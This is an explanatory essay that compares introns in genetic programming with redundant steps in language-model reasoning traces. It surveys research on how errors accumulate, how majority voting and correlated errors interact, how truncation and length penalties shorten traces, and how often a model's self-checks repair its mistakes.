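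The reason may be that a change that misses the working code cannot improve it. Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that a bloated program is harder to damage but also harder to improve. If a program with 10 working nodes grows from 20 nodes to 1,000, the computer has to create and test about 50 times as many children to try the same number of changes to the working part. The protection is therefore worthwhile for a program that is already as good as it can be, but not for one that still needs much improvement. Huang and colleagues' analysis supports a similar approach for linear programs, which is to keep them as small as the task allows and change several instructions at a time.

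### Protecting code without introns

Researchers can instead build protection into crossover itself. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Kocherovsky and Banzhaf, 2025) studies programs made of a fixed number of nodes. Each node contains an operation and the addresses of its inputs, so a node might add the values of nodes 0 and 1. Crossover usually treats a program as one string of numbers and may cut it in the middle of a node. The child can then inherit a node that combines one parent's operation with the other parent's inputs.

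Kocherovsky and Banzhaf restricted crossover to swapping whole nodes. They ran each method 50 times on each of ten problems that involve finding a formula. For the target x⁵ − 2x³ + x, keeping nodes whole reduced the median error of a simple one-cut crossover from 0.0172 to 0.0059. The change helped on most problems, although on one of the harder ones the error rose slightly, from 0.0335 to 0.0352. Mutation also worked better in most cases when it replaced an entire node instead of altering part of it.

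This experiment shows that breaking up working code does damage, so introns could plausibly be useful by reducing it. It also shows that a search can avoid some of the damage without extra code. Whole-node crossover protects the inside of each node but still allows large changes to the program, whereas introns shield working code from good and bad changes alike. The experiment does not test whether protection causes bloat, because the programs could not get longer.

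### Protection as an effect and as a cause

There is good evidence that introns can protect working code, although fragile introns such as x − x are the exception. Stevenson isolated the effect in a tiny program using two mutation rules, and Langdon's counts from a huge program show how strong it can be.

Protection is one cause of bloat among several. Soule and Heckendorn's result is difficult to explain unless large programs gained something from being harder to damage, and in Stevenson's runs long programs had an advantage only while their length protected them. But programs also grew when Soule and Foster kept damaged children out of the population, and Luke's trees grew faster when inviable code could not spread. In trees, size and depth may provide much of the protection without introns. The experiments used different kinds of program and different definitions of an intron, so their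 results cannot be combined to estimate how much bloat protection causes.

The number of introns in a program is therefore poor evidence of why they are there. A better test is to change how the damage occurs, as Stevenson did, and see whether the extra code still gives an advantage.

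## What can damage a chain of thought, and can extra length dilute the damage?

Stevenson's test can be applied to a reasoning trace as a thought experiment. If each response had a fixed number of errors regardless of length, redundant steps could absorb some of them, as introns absorb crossover. If each token carries its own risk of error, redundant steps can't absorb any errors and may even add to the risk.

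### Matching the parts

| Genetic programming | Reasoning model | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| An evolved program | A reasoning trace | Children inherit code, but later responses do not inherit a trace |
| Introns | Redundant steps | The model reads its redundant steps before it writes the next one |
| Crossover and mutation | Wrong tokens, sampled by chance | Errors enter while the model is writing, not afterwards |
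| Selection by fitness | Training on an outcome reward | Training changes the model's weights, not the trace |

The comparison is weakest on inheritance, because a trace can't pass on its redundant steps as a program passes on its introns. Introns can spread only because children inherit them, and a trace has no children. After the model solves the pen problem, its next response starts from a new problem and the same weights (the model's parameters). During training, a trace does affect the weights, but the update makes some tokens more or less probable in future and does not copy the trace.

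A model's weights are a better match for an inherited program than its chain of thought is, because they last. But training updates damage the weights, and redundant steps are text, so the steps could protect the weights only indirectly, for example if extra tokens diluted an update's effect on the useful tokens.

In an experiment with hardware faults, lasting damage reduced accuracy more than brief damage. For *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), researchers flipped one bit in each run of three small language models. A flip in an intermediate calculation disturbs a single pass through the model, and if the next token still comes out right, the rest of the response usually does too. A flip in a stored weight disturbs every token that follows. On a set of programming tasks, the models' average accuracy fell from 42.4% without faults to 40.2% when the flip hit a calculation while the model was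 reading the prompt, and to 38.2% when it hit a weight.

Genetic programming and language-model reasoning are still alike in two ways. Fitness and outcome rewards both depend only on the result, not on how it was produced, so inert material can accumulate in either system. In both, chance errors can also damage the parts that matter. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether redundant steps protect the answer within a single response, even though the trace is not inherited.

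### A risk at every token

A model samples each token at random, so a 1,000-token trace has ten times as many chances for an error as a 100-token trace. This resembles genetic programming with variation at a fixed rate per instruction, where introns do not protect the working code.

Suppose a problem needs 20 steps, each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and the model never repairs a mistake. All 20 steps succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proves the general version. If each step goes wrong with probability at most ε, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability is exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ if every step has error rate ε and the steps fail independently. The proof assumes that each step depends only on the current state of the reasoning, which Guo acknowledges is a simplification because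 a real model reads everything it has written so far.

Adding 80 inert steps leaves the probability of success at 0.82 if they can't affect the answer, because each of the 20 needed steps still has a 1% chance of failing. If each added step has even a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, perhaps by introducing a wrong number that a later step uses, the probability of success falls to 0.99²⁰ × 0.999⁸⁰, or about 0.755.

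Dilution would work if exactly one token went wrong in every response, whatever its length. The bit-flip experiment came close to this by introducing one fault per run. It used a maths word problem and tested 100 separate faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions the answer stayed right nearly every time, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. If a single fault landed at random, adding harmless tokens would make it less likely to hit those two positions. But the one-fault limit was part of the experiment's design, and a model in ordinary use can make more than one error per response.

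### Is the extra text at least harmless?

The most favourable view of long traces comes from Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only a few "key" tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%, carry most of the risk, and that the error rate on the rest falls towards zero as the text gets longer. For a text of n tokens, k of them key, they estimate the probability of success as

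```
(1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)
```

where `e_key` and `e_non` are the error rates of the two kinds of token. The calculation with 20 needed steps and 80 inert ones has the same form. If `e_non` is close to zero, inert text costs almost nothing. But it doesn't help either, because adding non-key tokens leaves the first factor unchanged. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis rather than a derivation, and say that the three quantities have yet to be measured together on a single benchmark.

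A separate paper, also called *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), is less favourable to dilution. It assumes that the error rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points with every step, because keeping track of earlier results becomes harder. If the error rate starts at 1%, a trace of 20 necessary steps would succeed about 66% of the time. If those 20 steps were spread evenly through a trace of 100, it would succeed about 27% of the time, even if the other 80 could do no harm of their own. This probably exaggerates the harm from redundant text, since the increase applies to steps that update a running state, and a row of dots may not have the same effect.

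The researchers also found that a mistake at one step made a mistake at the next more likely. This is another difference from programs, where mutating an absolute intron doesn't affect the rest of the program. If a model makes a mistake in a line it didn't need, that mistake is still in the input to every later line.

Long responses contain more errors, but that is weak evidence that length causes them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a model for one move at a time in a puzzle. About one in 1,000 short responses was wrong, compared with about one in ten responses longer than roughly 700 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues think the model had usually become confused first and then written too much.

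Under these accounts, inert text may be harmless or harmful, but it does not lower the risk to the needed steps, so it cannot protect an answer by dilution.

### Extra steps that carry information

Some additional steps make an answer more reliable because they make the remaining work easier. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats each step as a choice among several options. In their model, the chance of choosing wrongly grows as a power of the number of options, and the whole trace's error is at most the sum of its steps' errors.

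Suppose the error from each choice grows with the square root of the number of options. One choice among 64 answers then produces 8 units of error. Two successive choices among 8 options cover the same 64 answers with a total error of about 5.7 units, and three choices among 4 produce 6. Six yes-or-no choices produce about 8.5, which is worse than answering at once. Breaking up the problem therefore helps only up to a certain number of steps. An inert step doesn't break up any choice, so in this model it can only add error.

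Repetition can also carry information. Suppose the model makes three independent attempts at each of the 20 steps and continues with the majority answer. A step now fails only if at least two attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

```
3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003
```

The error per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, so all 20 steps succeed with probability 0.994. Guo's bound for this scheme gives a consistent failure rate of at most 3 × 20 × 0.01², or 0.6%.

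The other two attempts protect the answer by supplying evidence about whether the first one failed. They don't draw errors away from the first attempt, which still fails 1% of the time. Extra steps like these may be worth taking even though they would often look redundant afterwards. In 82% of problems, all 20 first attempts are right, and one could delete the other 40 attempts without changing the answer.

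Meyerson and colleagues used voting on a much larger scale. Their puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system, MAKER, kept asking a small model for an answer until one candidate led every other by k votes. If a single attempt is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

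```
p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)
```

If each attempt at a move has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, trying each move only once has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises the probability to about 0.35, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 0.999. MAKER used a lead of three and made every move correctly.

### One model's attempts are not independent

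These calculations assume that a wrong first attempt makes a wrong second attempt no more likely. But an average error of 1% can arise in different ways. The model might have a 1% chance of slipping on any step, or it might always get one kind of step in a hundred wrong and never fail on the others. With a single attempt at each step, these cases look identical. Voting tells them apart:

| Source of the 1% error | One attempt per step | Majority of three | Unlimited votes |
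|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 0.82 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Half random, half steps it always gets wrong | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only steps it always gets wrong | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Each figure is the probability that all 20 steps succeed. In the middle row, three votes remove nearly all the random slips, so further votes make little difference.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives this limit in a theorem. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a case in which a single vote is right less than half the time. If the model is right 60% of the time on every step, enough votes will still find the right answer, and shared influences only slow the process down. But if it is right 40% of the time and its wrong attempts agree, three votes lower its accuracy to about 35%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026)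 likewise finds that when errors tend to occur together, the error rate stays above zero however large the committee is.

A common shorthand treats N correlated attempts as the equivalent of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with ρ = 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more attempts could never raise the total above 1/ρ, or 3.3. Telling voters to use different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, did not solve the problem of correlated errors.

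The correlation can be far higher. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The typical correlation was 0.906, so 30 answers provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging answers scattered evenly around the truth would have reduced it by at least 74%.

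Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that the model's guesses at any one question were independent in the usual sense, since how far one guess strayed from the model's average did almost nothing to predict the next. But the average itself was wrong. If a model's guesses scatter around ten million and the true figure is one million, averaging more of them brings the result closer to ten million. Letting the models debate removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error almost unchanged.

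Their questions test knowledge as much as reasoning, and the models were small and had their thinking modes switched off. Voting can do much better on other tasks. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which it added 17.9 percentage points on school maths problems. They explain the difference by saying that gaps in knowledge produce the same error every time, whereas slips in reasoning vary between attempts. This is plausible, but they admit they can't tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

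In the Towers of Hanoi, most errors were probably slips. Two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves never failed on the same move, so the errors were not mostly shared. But at such low error rates, a modest amount of sharing might not show up. In the full puzzle, more moves started with two wrong votes than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed some of these shared errors.

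Using several models does not always solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Repeated steps in a trace are probably less independent than any of these votes. MAKER made a fresh request for each vote and showed the model only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. When the model in the pen problem repeats "42 + 8 = 50", its previous check is still in its context, and it will almost certainly copy the result.

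### Checks and retries

A check can also accept or reject a step, so that the model tries again only when something seems wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that keeps the first attempt to pass a check and gives up after R rejections. If the chance of rejection is at most ρ on each attempt (not the correlation above) and at most a share α of accepted steps are wrong, all N steps succeed with probability at least

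```
[(1 − ρ^R) · (1 − α)]^N
```

More retries bring the first factor closer to 1 but don't change the second. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong, the guarantee for 20 steps never rises above 82%, which is what the model achieved without any checks. To guarantee 99%, α must be below about 0.05%.

Suppose the model still gets 1% of steps wrong and a check catches 90% of those errors. About 0.1% of accepted steps are then wrong, and with enough retries all 20 steps are correct about 98% of the time. If the check also rejects 10% of the correct steps, that figure hardly changes, although the model has to make more attempts. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) build their theory in *Verify to Amplify* on the fact that rejecting a correct step usually only means another try, while accepting a wrong one lets the error grow. They prove that a good enough checker can make a generator reliable even if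 it has only a small chance of getting each step right.

Both results depend on conditions that a single trace may not meet. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected attempt has no effect on the next one, but in a trace the rejected attempt stays in the text. Balcan and colleagues assume that a checker can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. They train the checker separately by showing it where reasoning first goes wrong. A model that checks its own work uses the same weights that produced the mistake, and may have the same blind spots.

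Checks might still protect an answer by correcting it, which inert text cannot do. They protect it better if they don't fail on the same steps that the model gets wrong.

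## How much of a reasoning trace can be removed, and what is lost?

The most direct way to test whether redundant steps protect an answer is to remove them, as Haynes did with introns. Researchers can cut a finished trace short or train a model to write less. Both methods often remove a lot of text with little loss of average accuracy. The removed steps could still be protective, because steps that save one answer in a hundred from error would look useless in the other ninety-nine.

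### Cutting a trace short

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* measures redundancy by interrupting the model. The researchers divide a correct trace into N steps, keep only the first few, and add the marker that normally ends the reasoning, followed by the start of a sentence giving the final answer. The model then has to answer at once. The smallest number of steps that produces the right answer is the critical point, c, and the redundancy ratio is

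```
1 − c / N
```

Suppose the model can solve the pen problem after line 2 of the seven-line trace, but not after line 1. The critical point is 2 and the ratio is 1 − 2/7, or about 71%. Line 5, which subtracts 42 from 50, counts as redundant because the model can do the subtraction without writing it down. Line 1, the pointless smaller case, does not count as redundant because the test removes steps only from the end.

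The researchers used 60 school problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 150 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Four models attempted each problem three times, producing 2,520 traces, of which 1,880 were correct. The table shows the average redundancy ratio of the correct traces. The "outside judge" is GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that read the same partial traces and gave its own answer.

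| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH-500 | MATH-500, outside judge | Hardest MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 58% | 69% | 58% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 60% | 91% | 60% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 68% | 34% | 61% | 52% | 46% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 34% | 91% | 31% | 83% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median critical point was the first step. The researchers never tried removing that step too, so a critical point of 1 may only mean that the model could have solved the problem without any written reasoning. The outside judge's lower figures fit this explanation, since a weaker solver would need more of the trace. For Qwen3, where the gap is widest, the researchers instead think the model is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style.

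Harder problems need more of the trace. DeepSeek-R1's average critical point rose from 1.6 steps at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 19 at the hardest, and Qwen3's rose from 1 to about 30. On one base-conversion problem, DeepSeek-R1 needed all 45 steps it wrote.

The researchers also deleted steps one at a time. For any model on either benchmark, at most 8.9% of the steps were critical, meaning that deleting them changed the answer. But this test leaves every other step in place, including any that repeat the deleted one or state the answer. With QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the trace was always enough for the judge. If two steps do the same job, like the duplicated code in Haynes's programs, deleting either one alone can leave the answer unchanged even though the model needs at least one of them.

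### What an early answer cannot show

The redundancy ratio depends on the first point at which the model would answer correctly if forced to answer, even if it would answer wrongly at later points. Suppose a model would answer correctly after step 3, makes a mistake at step 5, and corrects it with a check at step 9. The critical point is step 3, so the check counts as redundant even though the model needed it to correct the mistake.

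Some later steps can also be useful even when the average redundancy ratio is high. Imagine 100 correct traces of ten steps each. In 97 of them, the model has the answer after step 2, and the other eight steps change nothing. In the other three, it makes a mistake by step 2 and corrects it only at step 10. The average redundancy ratio is 77.6%, but stopping every trace after step 2 would turn three right answers into wrong ones.

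Finding the critical point requires the answer key, so it can't be used to decide when to stop a model. The researchers tried a rule that doesn't need the key: stop DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps end with the same number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate result before doing the final calculation.

Stopping a trace early can even improve accuracy when the answer key is used to decide where to stop. In *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ended each trace once the model was confident of the correct answer. Accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 46.0% to 48.4%, because the model could no longer abandon a right answer. But this procedure stops only traces that are already right and lets the others continue until the model finds its mistake or ends the trace,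 so it can show the harm that late checks do but not their benefits.

### Rewarding shorter answers

A model trained to write less has to decide for itself what to leave out. Researchers usually train it with a length penalty, which lowers the reward of longer responses. In the simplest version, as *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes it, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns

```
1 − γ · length
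```

If γ is 0.0001, a right answer earns 0.8 after 2,000 tokens and 0.4 after 6,000. After 12,000 tokens it earns −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer earns. Hard problems tend to need the longest traces, so a penalty like this discourages reasoning where the model most needs it.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by comparing each response only with other correct responses to the same problem. A right answer earns

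```
1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)
```

where α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, a right answer of average length earns 0.90, one that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. However long it is, a right answer earns at least 0.8 and always beats a wrong one.

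They trained two small models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by learning from its traces. With α at 0.1, the larger model's average response on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, its responses to AIME problems fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. The penalty caused only part of this reduction, since the same training with α at zero also shortened the responses. Compared with that training, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K, where the models needed the text least, but by only 22% on the AIME.

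Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealised setting, the penalty does not reduce accuracy. The proof assumes that the model can learn to give the same correct response every time it sees a given problem. Such a model never makes a chance error, so checking its work would not make it more accurate. The proof therefore does not cover cases where redundant steps might protect an answer.

The penalty can also affect training much more than α suggests, because the standard advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every response in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies that difference. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response gets an advantage of √3 (about 1.73), however small α is. A right answer gets the same advantage when only 4 of 16 responses are right. Arora and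 Zanette found that dividing by the standard deviation made both length and accuracy fall sharply, so they left that step out.

### When shortening goes too far

Accuracy falls further as the length penalty increases. Arora and Zanette's models lost the most accuracy at an α of 0.4, the strongest penalty tested, probably because the responses shrank too fast for the models to adapt.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) describes how the effect of a length penalty changes during training. At first, shorter responses are more likely to be right, so rewarding brevity and rewarding correctness push the model in roughly the same direction. This correlation weakens as training continues, and the penalty, which has been removing redundant text, starts to remove reasoning the model needs. A stronger penalty loses more accuracy for the same reduction in length, and accuracy also falls on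 competition problems outside the training set.

When a model's responses are already short, less can be removed without losing accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 0.005 per token. Its responses to GSM8K problems averaged 78 tokens before training and 29 after 50 steps, while accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. On a harder benchmark unlike its training data, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%, a proportionally larger loss.

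Results also depend on how a penalty treats individual steps. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), penalizing every step by the same amount badly damaged performance on the AIME. Dividing a fixed total penalty evenly among the steps preserved average accuracy but saved less text. A penalty that varied across steps kept the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

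Shorter traces can also be more accurate. *CRISP* (2026) explains this by assuming that every token has the same small chance of ruining the answer. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a 4,000-token trace succeeds 67% of the time and a 2,800-token trace 76% of the time. But the calculation counts checking steps as possible sources of error and leaves out their chance of correcting one, so it cannot show whether the deleted tokens were useful.

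### Cutting only what looks unnecessary

Some methods try to keep the reasoning that leads to the answer and remove only what follows it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues turned their truncation test into a training method called SPAE. After each step, they ask the model for a provisional answer and score it against the answer key. Once the model is confidently right, later steps count as checking and get less credit for the final success. The first such step gets about 68% of the credit it would otherwise get, and this share gradually falls to 50% for later ones. The method also rewards steps that bring the model closer to the right answer.

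On the AIME problems, SPAE reduced the average checking in a correct response from 1,511 tokens to 614, and accuracy rose from 46.0% to 51.1%. The share of wrong responses in which the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it fell from 8.1% to 2.65%.

The researchers also trained a version without the reduced credit for checking. Across six benchmarks, it scored 64.0% with an average of 7,517 tokens, compared with 63.9% and 6,825 tokens for the full method. Discouraging checks therefore shortened the traces and left average accuracy about the same. The accuracy gain came from the rest of the method, so it isn't evidence that most checks do harm. When the researchers reduced the credit for checking towards zero, accuracy fell to 62.7%. Some checks may have been useful, but a very mild reduction also scored slightly below no reduction, so part of the difference may be chance.

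*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which truncates responses during training but spares those to hard problems. The model answers each training problem 32 times. If all 32 answers are right, the method cuts off any response that runs more than three standard deviations over the average length. A response that is cut off before it gives its answer earns no reward. Only about 0.5% of responses are affected, yet the smallest model's responses to AIME problems shrank from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%.

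The cuts did not cause all of this. The model also received ordinary training on mathematics, which can raise accuracy by itself, and during training it could write no more than about 4,000 tokens per response. With a limit of 8,000, accuracy reached 52.2%. For the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, the AIME score fell from 72.4% to 65.3% under the stricter limit but rose slightly, to 73.2%, under the looser one. The stricter limit did no harm on the easier MATH-500, so an average over easy problems would have missed the loss.

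### Small average losses and rare failures

If redundant steps protect answers, they should matter most in the few cases where something has gone wrong, so average accuracy is a poor way to detect their effect. If they raised accuracy from 94% to 95%, a researcher would need nearly 4,000 independent answers from each model to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Average accuracy can also rise despite a loss of protection if training improves the model's ordinary reasoning enough to outweigh that loss.

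Giving a model several attempts at each problem can hide the loss. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) presents LC-R1, a method for removing the "invalid thinking" that follows a correct answer. The researchers found that at least one of k attempts was right almost equally often before and after shortening, for values of k up to 128. They conclude that the deleted text was redundant.

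But this measure tests whether a model can find the answer at all, while protection concerns how reliably it does so. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 50% to 40%, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds remains above 99.9%. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' tests of LC-R1 on the 2024 AIME, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, while the average accuracy of single attempts fell from 52.7% to 49.4%. LC-R1 had also cut the reasoning before the answer by about a third, so the lower accuracy does not show that the checks were useful.

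A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gives a better idea of what a rare failure might look like. The researchers trained the model on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty, at an α of 0.4, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up. They then asked both the original and the trained model to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one, "independant". The original model was right 94% of the time, and the one trained with the penalty was right 84% of the time.

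The original model checked the text word by word. In half of the shortened model's failures, it judged whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. Nearly all of the original model's checks would seem redundant afterwards because they were of correctly spelled words, but checking every word was the only way to be sure of finding the misspelled one. When the researchers told the shortened model to think step by step, it went back to the slower method, so it had kept the skill but used it less often.

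The result comes from only one text and about 100 attempts per model. The comparison was with the model before any of the extra training, so the training in mathematics may have contributed to the drop. Reading each word is also arguably part of the task rather than a redundant step.

In the same experiment, when asked to rewrite a program, the shortened model left out parts of the code that needed no changes. Its performance recovered when the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part did need a change. Shortening also had an apparent benefit in a test that used multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed its answer, the shortened model was more likely to state in its trace that it had relied on the hint, even when the researchers compared traces of the same length.

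### Are shortened models more fragile?

A direct test of protection would give the same problems to a model and to a version of it with shortened reasoning, once intact and once with a misleading detail or a corrupted step. If the shortened version did as well on the intact problems but worse on the altered ones, the missing text had probably been protecting the answer. Few published experiments come close to this. *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?* (2025) notes that research on the robustness of shortened reasoning is still limited. It tests two shortening methods on prompts that have been paraphrased or contain altered characters, and finds that both still work and that one is more robust. It does not show whether either method made the model more fragile than it was before.

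*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a broad test. It compares models with shortened traces to the originals on harmful requests, questions in many languages and questions that the accompanying text does not answer. After training with L1, a method for controlling trace length, Qwen3-8B resisted 58.8% of harmful requests, down from 68.8%, but did slightly better on the other two tasks. The same method hardly changed how a 1.5-billion-parameter model responded to harmful requests, but that model's recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

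Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may have lost steps in which it would have reconsidered a harmful or mistaken answer, or the extra training may have overwritten habits stored in its weights. Only the first would mean that the steps had protected the answer. One of their results favours the second. A model trained with a method called Thinkless became much worse at recognising unanswerable questions, falling from 53.2% to 36.4%. Missing text can't explain this drop, because the model's responses to those questions grew from 487 tokens to 691. They also trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of responses in which the shorter one was better. Its reasoning on standard mathematics problems became 19% shorter, with a much smaller loss of safety than under L1.

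Two other studies link longer reasoning to robustness, though neither tested models trained to be brief. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), rewriting part of a trace to express less doubt shortened the reasoning by about 60% for most models and made the answers less robust. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's answers varied less between differently worded prompts when its traces had more steps, though this benefit eventually levelled off.

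Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that each step shrinks the disturbance left by the previous one by a factor γ, which is less than 1, but that the altered prompt adds a new disturbance of up to C times the size of the alteration. After K steps, the total disturbance per unit of alteration is at most

```
A · γ^K + C · (1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ)
```

where A is the largest disturbance after the first step. They conclude that this limit falls as the number of steps grows. That is true only if A is greater than C / (1 − γ). By their own definitions, however, the first step starts from the same blank state whatever the prompt, so A cannot be greater than C, and the limit rises with every step instead. The experimental correlation doesn't depend on this argument, but it has a weakness of its own: the extra steps in a longer trace may be necessary ones.

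## How often do repeated checks correct a model's own mistakes?

A check protects the answer when it corrects a mistake. Training that discouraged checks left average accuracy about the same, which suggests that such corrections are uncommon. One can count them by comparing the first answer in each trace with the last.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this for eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces for problems from five mathematics benchmarks, and a separate language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer. Human reviewers checked a sample of 426 marks and accepted about 94% of them.

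Kang and colleagues count everything between one stated answer and the next as a check, which they call a "reflection". In the pen problem, line 5 gives the first answer, 8 euros, and lines 6 and 7 are two checks that confirm it. If line 2 had contained the error 6 × 7 = 48, these checks would have confirmed a wrong answer. A check can also turn a wrong answer right, turn a right answer wrong, or replace one wrong answer with another.

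Over 90% of the checks confirmed the answer the model already had, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also did a lot of their checking on easy problems. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per trace on MATH-500, which is easy for it, but only 3.7 times on the 2025 AIME.

### How many errors do the checks remove?

The 2% figure understates how useful checks are, because most first answers are already right and can't be corrected. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the models' final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than their first ones. The final answers therefore had 7% to 19% fewer errors, depending on the model. The checks used between a sixth and almost half of the tokens.

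Qwen3-8B gained the most. In the table, the last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

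Mistakes on easy problems may be easier to find, but some of these repairs may be miscounted. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while an answer in MATH-500 or OlympiadBench can be a formula or a list. If a problem has two solutions and the model states one before the other, the first solution alone might count as a wrong answer and the complete list as a correction.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) also warns that a model can appear to correct itself when it has only put its answer into a form the marking software can read. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's checks corrected no wrong answers and made three right ones wrong.

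Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it had stated an answer. Its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its traces became 30% shorter. The checks therefore seem to correct up to four answers in a hundred, though nearly all checks change nothing. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the small model that detected answers may have stopped some traces too soon. That would explain why accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell to 65.0%, below the 67.9% that the first answers had scored in the earlier analysis.

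### Repairs and breaks

Whether checking helps depends on how often it turns a wrong answer right (the repair rate, r), how often it turns a right answer wrong (the break rate, b), and how often the first answer is right (a). Final accuracy is

```
a · (1 − b) + (1 − a) · r  =  r + (1 − r − b) · a
```

Suppose a is 0.80, r is 0.30 and b is 0.02. Out of 1,000 problems, the model first gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Checking then corrects 60 of the wrong answers and makes 16 of the right ones wrong. The model ends with 844 right answers, an accuracy of 0.844.

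Suppose a better model gets 950 right at first and checks its work in the same way. Checking breaks 19 right answers and repairs only 15 wrong ones, so the score falls to 946. At this accuracy, checking helps only if b is below 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 1.6%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same accounting to show that the required ratio of repair rate to break rate rises quickly with first-answer accuracy. If 75% of first answers are right, the repair rate must be more than three times the break rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high. A break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, then lowers accuracy even if the check repairs every wrong answer, because there are so few to repair.

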